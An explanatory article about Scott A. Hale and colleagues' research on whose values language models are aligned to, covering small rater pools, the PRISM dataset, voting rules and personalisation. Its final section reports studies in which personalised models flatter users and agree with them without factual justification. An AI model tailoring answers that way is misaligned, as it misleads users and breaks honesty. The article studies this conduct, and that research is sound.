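# Scott A. Hale on whose preferences language models should be aligned to

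## Why choosing a model's values means choosing whose values count

Scott A. Hale is a social data scientist at the University of Oxford. Since 2023, he and a few co-authors have argued that choosing which values a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) should follow also means choosing whose values those are. They say most developers made the second choice by default, letting a few paid raters and whoever wrote the raters' instructions represent everyone else.

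The argument is about *alignment*, which means steering a model's behaviour towards a chosen set of preferences, values or goals. Much alignment research is about how to stop a powerful system from doing harm. Hale and his co-authors share that aim, but they ask who decides what good behaviour is, within the bounds of safety.

### Hale's part in the work

Hale came to the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social side of the internet, as a master's student in 2009 and has stayed. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) chose him as its next director in October 2025. He took over in January 2026 and became a full professor that August. He also directs research at Meedan, a non-profit that builds tools for digital literacy. On his institute page, *Professor Scott A. Hale*, he lists language model alignment first among his interests and declares past funding from Meta and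 Google, which both build the kind of models his papers criticise.

Seven papers set out the position. Hannah Rose Kirk, a doctoral student at the institute when the 2024 papers came out, is first author of all seven. Bertie Vidgen co-wrote them all, and Paul Röttger co-wrote the first five.

- *Personalisation within bounds*, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (March 2023): a criticism of how developers collect feedback, with a policy for models that adapt to individuals.
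- *The Empty Signifier Problem*, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (October 2023): an attack on the vagueness of the word "alignment".
- *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, by Kirk, Bean and colleagues (December 2023): a survey of the research on human feedback.
- *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (April 2024): the case for personalisation within limits, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.
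- *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (April 2024): ratings of model answers by 1,500 people, from a team of twelve authors.
- *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (February 2025): an essay, with Iason Gabriel and Christopher Summerfield, on how users and AI systems change each other.
- *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (May 2026): an experiment that brought 530 of the PRISM participants back to try personalised models.

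The claims below belong to Hale and his co-authors as a group. He is last author of six of the papers and shares last place on PRISM with Vidgen, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. The contribution statement that Kirk and colleagues attach to PRISM fits this pattern: Hale helped to conceive the project, design the data collection and advise on the analysis, while Kirk and Alexander Whitefield wrote the manuscript. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Kirk, Hale and Vidgen, 2024), a press release for the journal paper, quotes Hale alone once. He says that examining personalisation while the methods are still young is "the best way to create more inclusive and responsible technologies", which concerns timing more than whose values should count.

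### How human feedback training works

After its first training, a language model continues text by imitating what people wrote on the internet, including abuse. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this procedure into four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters rank them. Two answers at a time is usual.
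2. If more than one person judged the same answers, the developers combine the judgements, for instance by majority.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. In a common version, if answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
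4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring text. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model, since otherwise it can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

Raters see only a small fraction of the possible conversations. The reward model extends their choices to all the rest, so a quirk that a handful of raters share can appear in answers to millions of users. Newer methods still depend on particular people's judgements. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the raters' comparisons directly. In "constitutional" methods, a model judges the answers by written principles, so the results depend a good deal on who wrote the principles.

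### The tyranny of the crowdworker

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Hale and his co-authors complained that researchers were unclear about three things. Some used "alignment" to mean that a model follows instructions and does its task well, while others meant that it respects some shared human morality. Researchers also disagreed about whether a model should match instructions, intentions, preferences or values. These can differ, since a user may ask for flattery and enjoy it but still value honesty. Finally, few papers made clear whether the raters resembled the people who would use the model, or anyone else in particular.

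Many developers wrote detailed guidelines on what a "good" answer is, including for matters of taste on which people reasonably differ. They hired raters to apply them, typically fewer than 100 and mostly in the United States. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using web searches, five contractors supplied half of the data. For a 2022 Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless answers, about 20 workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". The phrase is a little unfair to the crowdworkers, who were paid to follow someone else's guidelines, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

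They also called it "implicit personalisation". A model that developers have fitted to twenty people is already personalised, but those people are not its users, and nobody told the users. This makes the familiar contrast between a neutral general model and a risky personalised one look doubtful, which is how they get from their criticism to their proposal that models should adapt openly to individuals.

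There is less evidence of how much harm the small pools did. The paper relies on a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that more feedback training gave models a liberal tilt and more polarised views on subjects such as gun rights and immigration. This links the tilt to feedback training but does not show that a larger or more varied pool would have removed it.

Most of the numbers come from the December 2023 survey. Kirk and colleagues searched titles in two archives of research papers up to February 2023, kept 57 papers, and added 38 from the reference lists, for a total of 95. Fifty of these used human feedback to steer large language models. Most of the fifty relied on fewer than 100 people, and only nine documented those people well, for example with demographic breakdowns. Where the papers gave details, the raters were overwhelmingly English-speaking Americans aged 25 to 34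 with master's degrees. The survey covers only papers in English and stops just before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so its figures are now dated.

The paper listed five unsolved problems: preferences and values are not universal; researchers define them inconsistently; feedback can never cover every situation; "good" is hard to turn into a rating task; and crowdworkers and social media users are neither representative nor sufficient. It asked developers to recruit more widely, attach an anonymous identifier to every rating, publish as much about raters' backgrounds as privacy allows, and study disagreement instead of averaging it away. It also recommended basing contested values on existing law, including human rights law, arguing that it is dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements with broad effects on society. That last proposal has democratic appeal, but laws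 differ between countries, so a company with users in many countries still has to choose which laws to follow.

### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* offers an explanation from political theory for why so few people objected to any of this at the time. The theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" to describe a word with no fixed content that different groups can all support, each with its own meaning in mind. He argued that whoever manages to give the word a particular meaning gains power, because they can present that meaning as everyone's. Hale and his co-authors argue that "aligned with human values" is an empty signifier. Hardly anyone opposes it, but the agreement lasts only as long as the phrase stays abstract.

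The question of which values a model should have cannot stay abstract, because training needs data. Someone has to write the instructions for raters, and someone has to read a pair of answers and choose one. At that point, the authors write, crediting an earlier paper by Gabriel, the question of "which" values becomes a question of "whose", in two ways. One group decides what properties an aligned model has, and often a different group interprets those properties case by case.

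The resulting framework has two choices. A developer can aim at something broad ("the better answer") or at specific traits ("honest", "harmless"). The feedback can be prescriptive, where raters apply the developer's definition, or descriptive, where they use their own. Here is how the word "helpful" would be interpreted in each combination.

| | Prescriptive: the developer defines the terms | Descriptive: the rater defines the terms |
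|---|---|---|
| Broad: an overall goal | "Pick the better answer." Guidelines add that helpful answers are better, and so are answers that save the reader time. | "Pick the better answer." There are no guidelines. The rater may reward helpfulness, or charm, or length. |
| Specific: a named trait | "Pick the more helpful answer." A manual with examples settles what "helpful" means. | "Pick the more helpful answer." The rater settles what "helpful" means. |

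There are real examples of all four cells. DeepMind's guidelines for GopherCite, a system that quotes its sources, resembled the top left cell. OpenAI gave its WebGPT contractors a video and detailed instructions on helpfulness (bottom left). Anthropic's 2022 team mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves (bottom right). A Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes belongs in the top right cell. Its makers describe the votes as a measure of helpfulness, though no Reddit user had agreed to vote on that basis.

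Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job, and a rater compares two answers. The short answer gives a firm recommendation in two sentences, and the long one sets out the considerations. Under the top left guidelines, the short answer is more likely to win because the developer decided that readers' time matters. Under a manual that equates helpfulness with full information, the long answer wins, whatever the rater privately thinks. Without a manual, the result depends on the rater. Someone who likes frank advice picks the short answer, and someone who thinks machines should not tell people how to live picks the long one. If raters also aren't told which trait to judge, the short answer may win because it sounded friendly, and people who later use the data can't tell that this was the reason.

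The framework also makes the crowdworker figures easier to interpret. OpenAI's five contractors were following OpenAI's definition, so their share of the data is weaker evidence of whose values went into the model. It is still some evidence, because the survey found low agreement between raters even under detailed guidelines. Anthropic's twenty used their own judgement on both harm and helpfulness, and Anthropic's paper did not account for who they were. The second case troubles Hale and his co-authors most. They warn that descriptive feedback looks open and democratic but often comes from an unrepresentative group, whose influence is harder to see than that of a written rule.

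They decline to say which cell is best. They ask developers to know their position and report it.

### Does naming the choice help to make it?

There is not much sign that developers have made their pools of raters more representative since 2021 and 2022, and outsiders cannot check because companies disclose too little. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The goals were still helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Most companies explained the form of the rating task, but it was often unclear who had chosen the goals, and companies seldom explained what should happen when goals conflict or how they selected and trained their raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists "Who is completing the data?" as an open question. *Strategic Polysemy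 in AI Discourse* (2026) suggests a motive for the silence: companies can sound ethical with little effort by using a term that suggests moral harmony to the public but means a narrow technical proxy to engineers.

Naming the choice narrows designers' options, because each role a rater can have brings its own rules. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Designers can overrule raters who merely extend their judgement, and should test them against reference answers. They must choose representatives at random or as a representative sample, and should not expect them to agree, since they are there partly because the public disagrees. Asking about roles also reveals a problem with Anthropic's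 twenty workers that would otherwise go unnoticed. They were not applying Anthropic's definition, nobody had picked them as experts on harm, and they represented no one, so it is hard to say why their judgement on contested cases should bind anybody.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think it is too early to ask whose preferences should count, because people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat ratings as votes. Hale and his co-authors had also noted in their survey that preferences are unstable. But the question of whose preferences count remains, because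 a developer who drops the inconsistent raters has changed whose judgements count and needs to check who was removed.

The most direct reply to the empty signifier paper is Peter and Devlin's *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). They agree that "alignment" is a placeholder and that the important question is whom models are aligned with, but they object that answering it clearly does not change who decides. They argue that models reproduce harmful views because of the institutions the models are aligned with, and that those institutions do not lose power by consulting more people. Their best example is an Anthropic exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model. The public's list overlapped little with the company's own, and Anthropic adopted one of the public's principles in its later models.

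Peter and Devlin would give control of a model to different groups depending on its use. For a chatbot that informs voters, they want democratic institutions in charge, with parties and citizens involved, and answers that show a range of reasonable views. For characters in a video game, they want the communities portrayed to train their own small add-ons to a shared model, license them to studios, and withdraw them if a storyline offends. Both cases are hypothetical and untested, and they admit that many communities lack the money and skill. Somebody would also have to decide who belongs to a community and who speaks for it, so the question of whose values count would remain within each community.

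Still, I think the example supports their point about the limits of transparency, because Anthropic asked for input, published the results, and then mostly kept its own list.

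## Asking more people, and more representative ones

At the end of 2023, Hale, Kirk and their colleagues addressed their complaint about small pools of raters by building PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from language models and then rated answers from 21 of them. They had three aims for the dataset, which are easy to confuse because a larger pool seems to serve them all.

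Participation means taking an active part in shaping a model. Most of the people whose writing was used to train language models had no say in this. Kirk and colleagues think that participation can be valuable in itself, as an act of justice, and that people know things about their communities' needs that developers don't.

Representation means that the sample mirrors a population. The reason for seeking it is more statistical, because anyone combining preferences into a verdict for a country needs a sample that resembles the country.

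Individual attribution means that each rating has a code that links it to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. Hale and his co-authors had urged other developers to do this. Without that link, nobody can check later whose preferences a model learned.

A project can achieve one of these aims without the others. A website where anybody may vote on a chatbot's rules is participatory, but it represents only the people who choose to vote. A random poll can represent a country's population and still let people do no more than choose between two options. The aims can also conflict. PRISM's census-matched samples from the UK and the US made it more representative of those two countries, but tilted the whole dataset towards them.

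### How PRISM worked

The team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They set quotas of 300 people each for the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to give each region a similar share.

Participants first completed a survey in which they wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave, described their own values, and used a slider to show how important various qualities were to them. The team then asked each person to have six conversations with the models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".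 The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The team gave no guidelines for the feedback, so participants used their own judgment.

The result was 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Ratings show how strongly somebody prefers an answer, and researchers can convert them into rankings but can't convert rankings into ratings. But people may use the scale differently, so one person's 80 may be another's 65. Kirk and colleagues admit that, in hindsight, collecting rankings as well might have been smarter.

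### What people asked for and what they rewarded

The survey recorded *stated* preferences, and the conversations recorded *contextual* ones, which people reveal when they rate actual answers. In the survey, nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged only 54, with scores spread in roughly a bell curve (standard deviation 26). This is a little awkward for a research programme about values, although a person who gives a low score may want a neutral model and still mind one that leans against their values.

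Stated preferences only weakly predicted the reasons people later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the available models or the design of the task may have interfered. A developer who trained on the survey could end up with a different model from one who trained on the ratings, even though both consulted the same people.

The stated preferences seem to last. When some participants returned two years later for PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed them their old instructions to the imaginary model, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This is some evidence that people don't make up such opinions on the spot, but it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half edited the instructions when given the chance.

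### How the choice of raters affects everyone else

In the first of three analyses using PRISM, Kirk and colleagues looked at who raises which topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. About 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked "Does God exist?" in nearly identical words. People disagreed about which answers were good even when the conversation was the same.

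The models' rankings also depended on who was rating them and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants were counted. A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided chat, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Samples of 100 people gave such noisy results that any of the top ten models had a fair chance of coming first. Some of this variation reflects the topics more than participants' preferences, because participants chose their own subjects and each saw only some of the models.

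The third analysis bears most directly on whose values count. Kirk and colleagues imagined a group of raters choosing one model for everybody based on their highest average rating, and calculated how well that model suited the rest of the population. They call this *welfare*, and measure it by the average rating people give the chosen model or by how often they rate it highest among the opening answers. For the raters, they repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the census-matched samples, and groups of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

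Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US, 100 men made a worse choice for the population than 100 representative people did, and groups from a single demographic tended to leave people outside that demographic worse off.

However, groups of 100 white raters appeared to serve the US population better on average than representative groups of the same size. For any given level of average welfare, the white-only groups were at least as likely to reach it, possibly because white people are the majority and 100 of them give a steadier estimate of majority taste. But non-white people did worse with the white-only groups. A developer who cared only about the national average would have no reason here to prefer the representative group, so the case for representation has to rest on who bears the losses or on people's right to a say.

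Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was the first choice of most people. The most successful model in the US sample had a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating when it appeared beside three randomly chosen rivals. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the figure could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Participants who rated a rival higher may still have liked the model, since some could have given it 84 and the rival 86.

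### A toy example: ten users and two models

For example, suppose seven users rate model A at 80 and model B at 70, while three users rate A at 50 and B at 70. A has the higher average rating, 71 to 70, and seven of the ten users prefer it, so A scores higher on both of PRISM's welfare measures. But choosing A over B lowers the rating by 20 points for each of the three users and raises it by only 10 for each of the seven.

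Small changes would also reverse the result. If one of the seven shared the tastes of the three, B would win by 70 to 68. B would also win if the seven were slightly more cautious with the slider and gave A 78.

Much depends on the *unit of alignment*, meaning whose preferences a model is fitted to. Suppose four of the seven and one of the three live in a northern town, and the other five live in a southern one.

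| Unit of alignment | Model chosen | Average rating | Who gets the model they like less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | A for everyone | 71 | Three people |
| Town | A in the north, B in the south | 72 | One person in the north, three in the south |
| Individual | Each person's favourite | 77 | Nobody |

Choosing by town raises the average slightly but disappoints more people than choosing for everyone at once, because most southerners prefer A and their town gets B. Choosing by person looks best, which is one reason Hale and his co-authors are drawn to personalisation. But the table counts only a model's effect on the person who uses it. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted "anti-woke" models that argue in a debate, and others who wanted neutrality. If millions of voters talk to models that argue for one side, the people who wanted neutrality also live with the consequences,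 which individual ratings don't measure.

### Does wider feedback change the trained model?

The welfare analysis only chose among existing models. Later studies, which trained new ones, suggest that recruitment affects the result, though the size of the effect is less clear.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM's ratings to test a method for filling citizens' assemblies. The method holds a lottery over panels that meet quotas for age, religion, education and so on, and gives people from scarce groups as good a chance of selection as the quotas allow. One model was trained on the ratings of a 145-person panel and another on those of all 1,394 usable raters. A separate AI model then compared how well the two followed 75 principles from Anthropic's exercise with the American public. The panel's model won 62% of the comparisons,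 with about a tenth of the data.

The test favoured the panel, which was selected to match US demographics and then compared with an American list of principles. Yet only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US studies. The lottery filled the other places with people from Britain and elsewhere who fitted the quotas for age, religion or education. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect stand-ins for values and do not provide full democratic legitimacy.

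Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), trained separate models on different groups' feedback. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', but these gaps were only three to five percentage points. How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made more difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority verdict. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the harm seems to come from the majority vote rather than from combining ratings in general. One weakness is that a separate AI model, GPT-4o-mini,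 scored the results. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but it scored every group's model by a standard that none of the groups had set.

PRISM-X is a more direct test, because the judges were people who had supplied the feedback. Kirk and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together. Participants preferred its opening answer in 28.5% of four-way contests, compared with 22% for the original Llama. Tailoring a model to the individual added little. But the pooled model wrote longer answers, and much of its lead disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They also didn't train a model on an equal amount of feedback from a narrow group, so the experiment can't show that the raters' diversity helped.

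### Who is still missing, and which answers are missing

PRISM's participants were all English speakers who used a website for paid work, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this under a heading that includes the words "Still the 'tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker'". Some regional labels are also broader than the samples they describe. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset covering several countries, criticises PRISM for its Western tilt and its narrow range of values.

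Larger projects have followed, but adding participants solves only part of the problem. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people compared 28 models. The participant quotas included political affiliation, which PRISM's demographic questions left out, but all the participants were in the UK or the US.

Recruiting more people also can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that no model gives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every model offers secular comfort, the ratings can't show this difference, however many believers take part.

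To see how common this is, the team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Respondents chose among hand-picked answers that ranged from traditional to secular values, and from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models the team tested, answering in English, clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

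Zhang and colleagues then tried four training methods on PRISM's original answers. All four did poorly at steering a model towards any of these values, but they did better with more varied answers. I think this is the most useful criticism of PRISM because it comes with an easy remedy. Kirk and colleagues had noticed part of this problem themselves, warning that existing models had already been tuned to particular norms, which limited the preferences participants could express.

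### Being asked and being heard

People in a representative sample can still want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues concede that satisfying preferences may not be the same as serving people's well-being. Some participants wanted humanlike models despite evidence that these can do harm, and others may have picked an offensive model because it was more fun to talk to. Adding raters does not help if most people share the same harmful preferences. In PRISM-X, training on participants' ratings made models more flattering, and using such models may in turn change what people prefer.

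Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback but do not propose any. They recommend publishing disagreements before combining them, especially where some people's position gives them a better claim to say what is harmful. This is in tension with counting everyone equally. If women are better placed to recognise sexist abuse, for example, a census-matched panel may give them too little weight on that question.

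They also call participation in PRISM "thin". The raters earned an hourly wage, and some wrote to say they had enjoyed the task or learned from it, but people who give such feedback don't usually share in the profits from the models they improve. The researchers also couldn't give the raters any power over the models companies release. This matters because, on Coyne's account, raters have authority over a model only if they represent the public *and* the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. PRISM could try to represent the public, but only a developer could agree to be bound.

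### How to combine the answers

Even a perfect sample leaves open what to do when people disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Training already combines people's preferences through the reward model, but in a hidden way.

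They give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

- Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first places drops out. That is C. Four of its six supporters move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.
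- Under ranked pairs, the options meet two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a circle. The rule discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

Each option wins under one of the rules, even though people's preferences stay the same. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five reasonable conditions at once. The method should work for any set of preferences, produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. The usual response is to let people's views of other options affect how two options are ordered. Ratings like PRISM's contain more information than rankings, but averaging them assumes that everybody uses the slider in the same way.

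Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a rule openly, along with who gives feedback and in what form, but they don't say which rule is best. Hale and his co-authors similarly ask for openness about disagreement. Social choice theory makes that request more precise because it can show what is lost under each rule.

It may also be possible to avoid choosing one view over the others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of model that preserve disagreement. Asked whether assisted dying is wrong, an "Overton" model would set out all the reasonable views. A "steerable" model would answer from whichever perspective the user requested. A "distributional" model would give each answer as often as people in some population do, so if 70% of them thought assisted dying acceptable, it would give that answer 70% of the time. Somebody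 would still have to decide which views are reasonable, which perspectives are available, or which population to copy.

Coyne would choose the method according to the question. When the question is whether a medicine dose is accurate, raters are a source of evidence, so they need relevant knowledge. To find out whether a phrase offends a community, a developer needs a representative sample and should keep the spread of opinion. For uncovering many kinds of harm, diversity among raters matters more than matching the census, because a small group may notice what the majority would miss. On political controversies, representatives of the public should have real authority, while a company can reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful.

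This suggests that PRISM's three aims require different kinds of work, and that no single pool of raters needs to do it all. Coyne therefore recommends separate feedback processes for separate qualities. A developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality when, say, accuracy and inoffensiveness conflict, and Coyne concedes that this decision again raises the question of who should have authority.

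## Fitting a model to one person, and where to stop

In the example of ten users and two models, giving each person their favourite model beat every shared choice if only the user's own experience counted. Hale and his co-authors see personalisation as one way to avoid choosing a single set of values for everybody, but they have doubts about it. In Kirk and colleagues' press release for the 2024 journal paper, Vidgen said personalised models feel like "an obvious win", but that this is true "only up to a point".

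### What personalised alignment means

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word). At each step it gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far, written p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). Multiplying the probabilities of the words that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

In the journal paper, Kirk and colleagues define personalised alignment as adapting the model's output to an individual user. The probability of each word then depends on the user as well as the earlier words: p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user *i*. For example, if a user asks for a cake recipe and the model has written "Bake at", the most likely next word might be "350" for an American and "180" for a French user.

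The formula doesn't specify what the model knows about the user or how it uses that knowledge. In the 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues separated three kinds of personalisation. A model can adapt its style, for example by giving short answers to someone who likes them. It can use knowledge about the user, such as the fact that a pupil hasn't learned fractions yet. It can also adapt to the user's values, for example by answering a moral question from within their religion. Most of the argument about limits concerns values.

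Personalised alignment also differs from letting people choose an existing model that suits them. Kirk and colleagues compare the two to a bespoke suit and one off the shelf. The ten users in the example were in the second situation, since each got the better of two existing models. Kirk and colleagues concede that many of the benefits and risks are the same if a small community shares a model made for it.

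### The argument, step by step

The papers never set out the argument as a list, but it runs roughly like this.

1. People legitimately disagree about how a model should answer.
2. No single model suits them all.
3. Fitting models to individuals avoids imposing one group's values on everyone else.
4. But a person's private choices can harm that person and others.
5. So personalisation needs limits.

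The first step is easy to accept for matters of style, where readers can want different things without being wrong. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of readers who want a technical idea explained in formal notation and readers who want an analogy.

Politics is harder, because much depends on the word "legitimately". In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues would let models express different political views, but only "within the limits of liberal democratic values", which rules out fascism. Most readers will probably agree, but somebody has to make that value judgement before any personalising begins, so the argument starts by relying on some of the limits it is meant to justify.

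### How much does individual tailoring add?

PRISM partly supports the second step, since no model was most people's first choice. But it tested existing models, and a better shared one might have suited nearly everybody.

PRISM-X tested this. Kirk and colleagues asked the returning participants to talk to four models side by side, without telling them which was which. One was the original Llama, and another, the pooled model, was trained on everyone's ratings. The individual model was trained on the same ratings, each linked to the person who gave it. The prompted model received a written description of the participant instead of extra training.

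The individual model had a code for each participant, made of ten artificial "words" that were strings of numbers, which it processed before every prompt. Each code was a mixture of patterns from a shared set. Training adjusted the patterns and each person's mixture until the model favoured the answers that person had rated higher. A generic code, trained at the same time, would be used for people who were not in the training data.

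| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on people's feedback. Identifying whose feedback it was added about 1.5 points to the rating and ten cents to the weekly price. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between the individual and pooled models was not statistically significant. But the individual model kept a clear lead over the original after the researchers adjusted for the length of its answers, so its codes seem to have captured something besides a preference for long replies.

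This makes the second step weaker than it looked in 2023. A single model may suit most people nearly as well as their own would, if enough different people train it. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model was already slightly personal, because people with particular tastes ask particular questions, and the participants may have come back with the same subjects as two years before. The averages also don't show whether people with unusual preferences, for whom personalisation matters most, gained more.

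The poor result for prompting needs careful interpretation, because most commercial chatbots personalise by adding information about the user to the prompt. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did little to optimise the prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why they did poorly. Prompting probably works better in the strongest commercial systems.

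### When the model has to guess

Personalisation is most convincing as a way to avoid imposing values when users state their own values. If the model infers them instead, it may treat the user as a typical member of some group and so impose that group's values on them.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's political answers can shift to suit a user. In the first, the user states an opinion and the model goes along with it. In the second, the model has only an identity label, so it has to infer the user's opinion from a stereotype and adjust its answers to match. A churchgoer who supports abortion rights would then get answers suited to someone who opposes them. Kirk and colleagues list this risk as "essentialism and profiling" in both versions of their paper.

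The guesses are often wrong, too. In PRISM-X, participants rated prompted models 52 on average when the models received only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment. The average was 59 for models that received a summary of the person's views and past choices, and 65 for the individual model. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and instructions. After reading a participant's four conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time. Random picks would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

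### Four benefits and the risks that come with them

The journal paper lists nine benefits and eleven risks, which Kirk and colleagues drew from existing lists of AI harms and from research on social media and recommender systems. They don't rank these by likelihood or severity. Their main point is that a benefit and a risk often have the same cause, as four pairs show.

The first pair is usefulness and dependency. A tutor that remembers what a pupil finds difficult can explain things faster, and a financial adviser that knows a client's budget can give more relevant advice. The better this personalisation works, the more people may rely on the model, even when it is wrong. Companies may have a reason to encourage that reliance, just as social media firms keep people scrolling to sell advertising. In an early and mildly reassuring result, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues,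 2026) found that personalisation didn't make people accept more of a chatbot's impossible suggestions, though the trial lasted only five days.

Respecting a user's values can also reinforce their biases. When asked to describe a wedding, OpenAI's WebGPT described a Western one. A personalised model could start from the user's own culture, but knowing about the user also makes it easier to tell them what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented people, each written to invite agreement that the facts didn't justify. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement in every model, by about seven percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause seems to be the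 match between profile and user.

People's own ratings can also push a model towards flattery and easy agreement. In PRISM-X, an extra point for these on a ten-point scale went with a rating about two points higher out of 100, even when answers were equally long. But the effect varies by model. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the increase ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also reports that profiles had no such effect in some models, and suggests that a better answer would recognise the user's political views and still bring in others.

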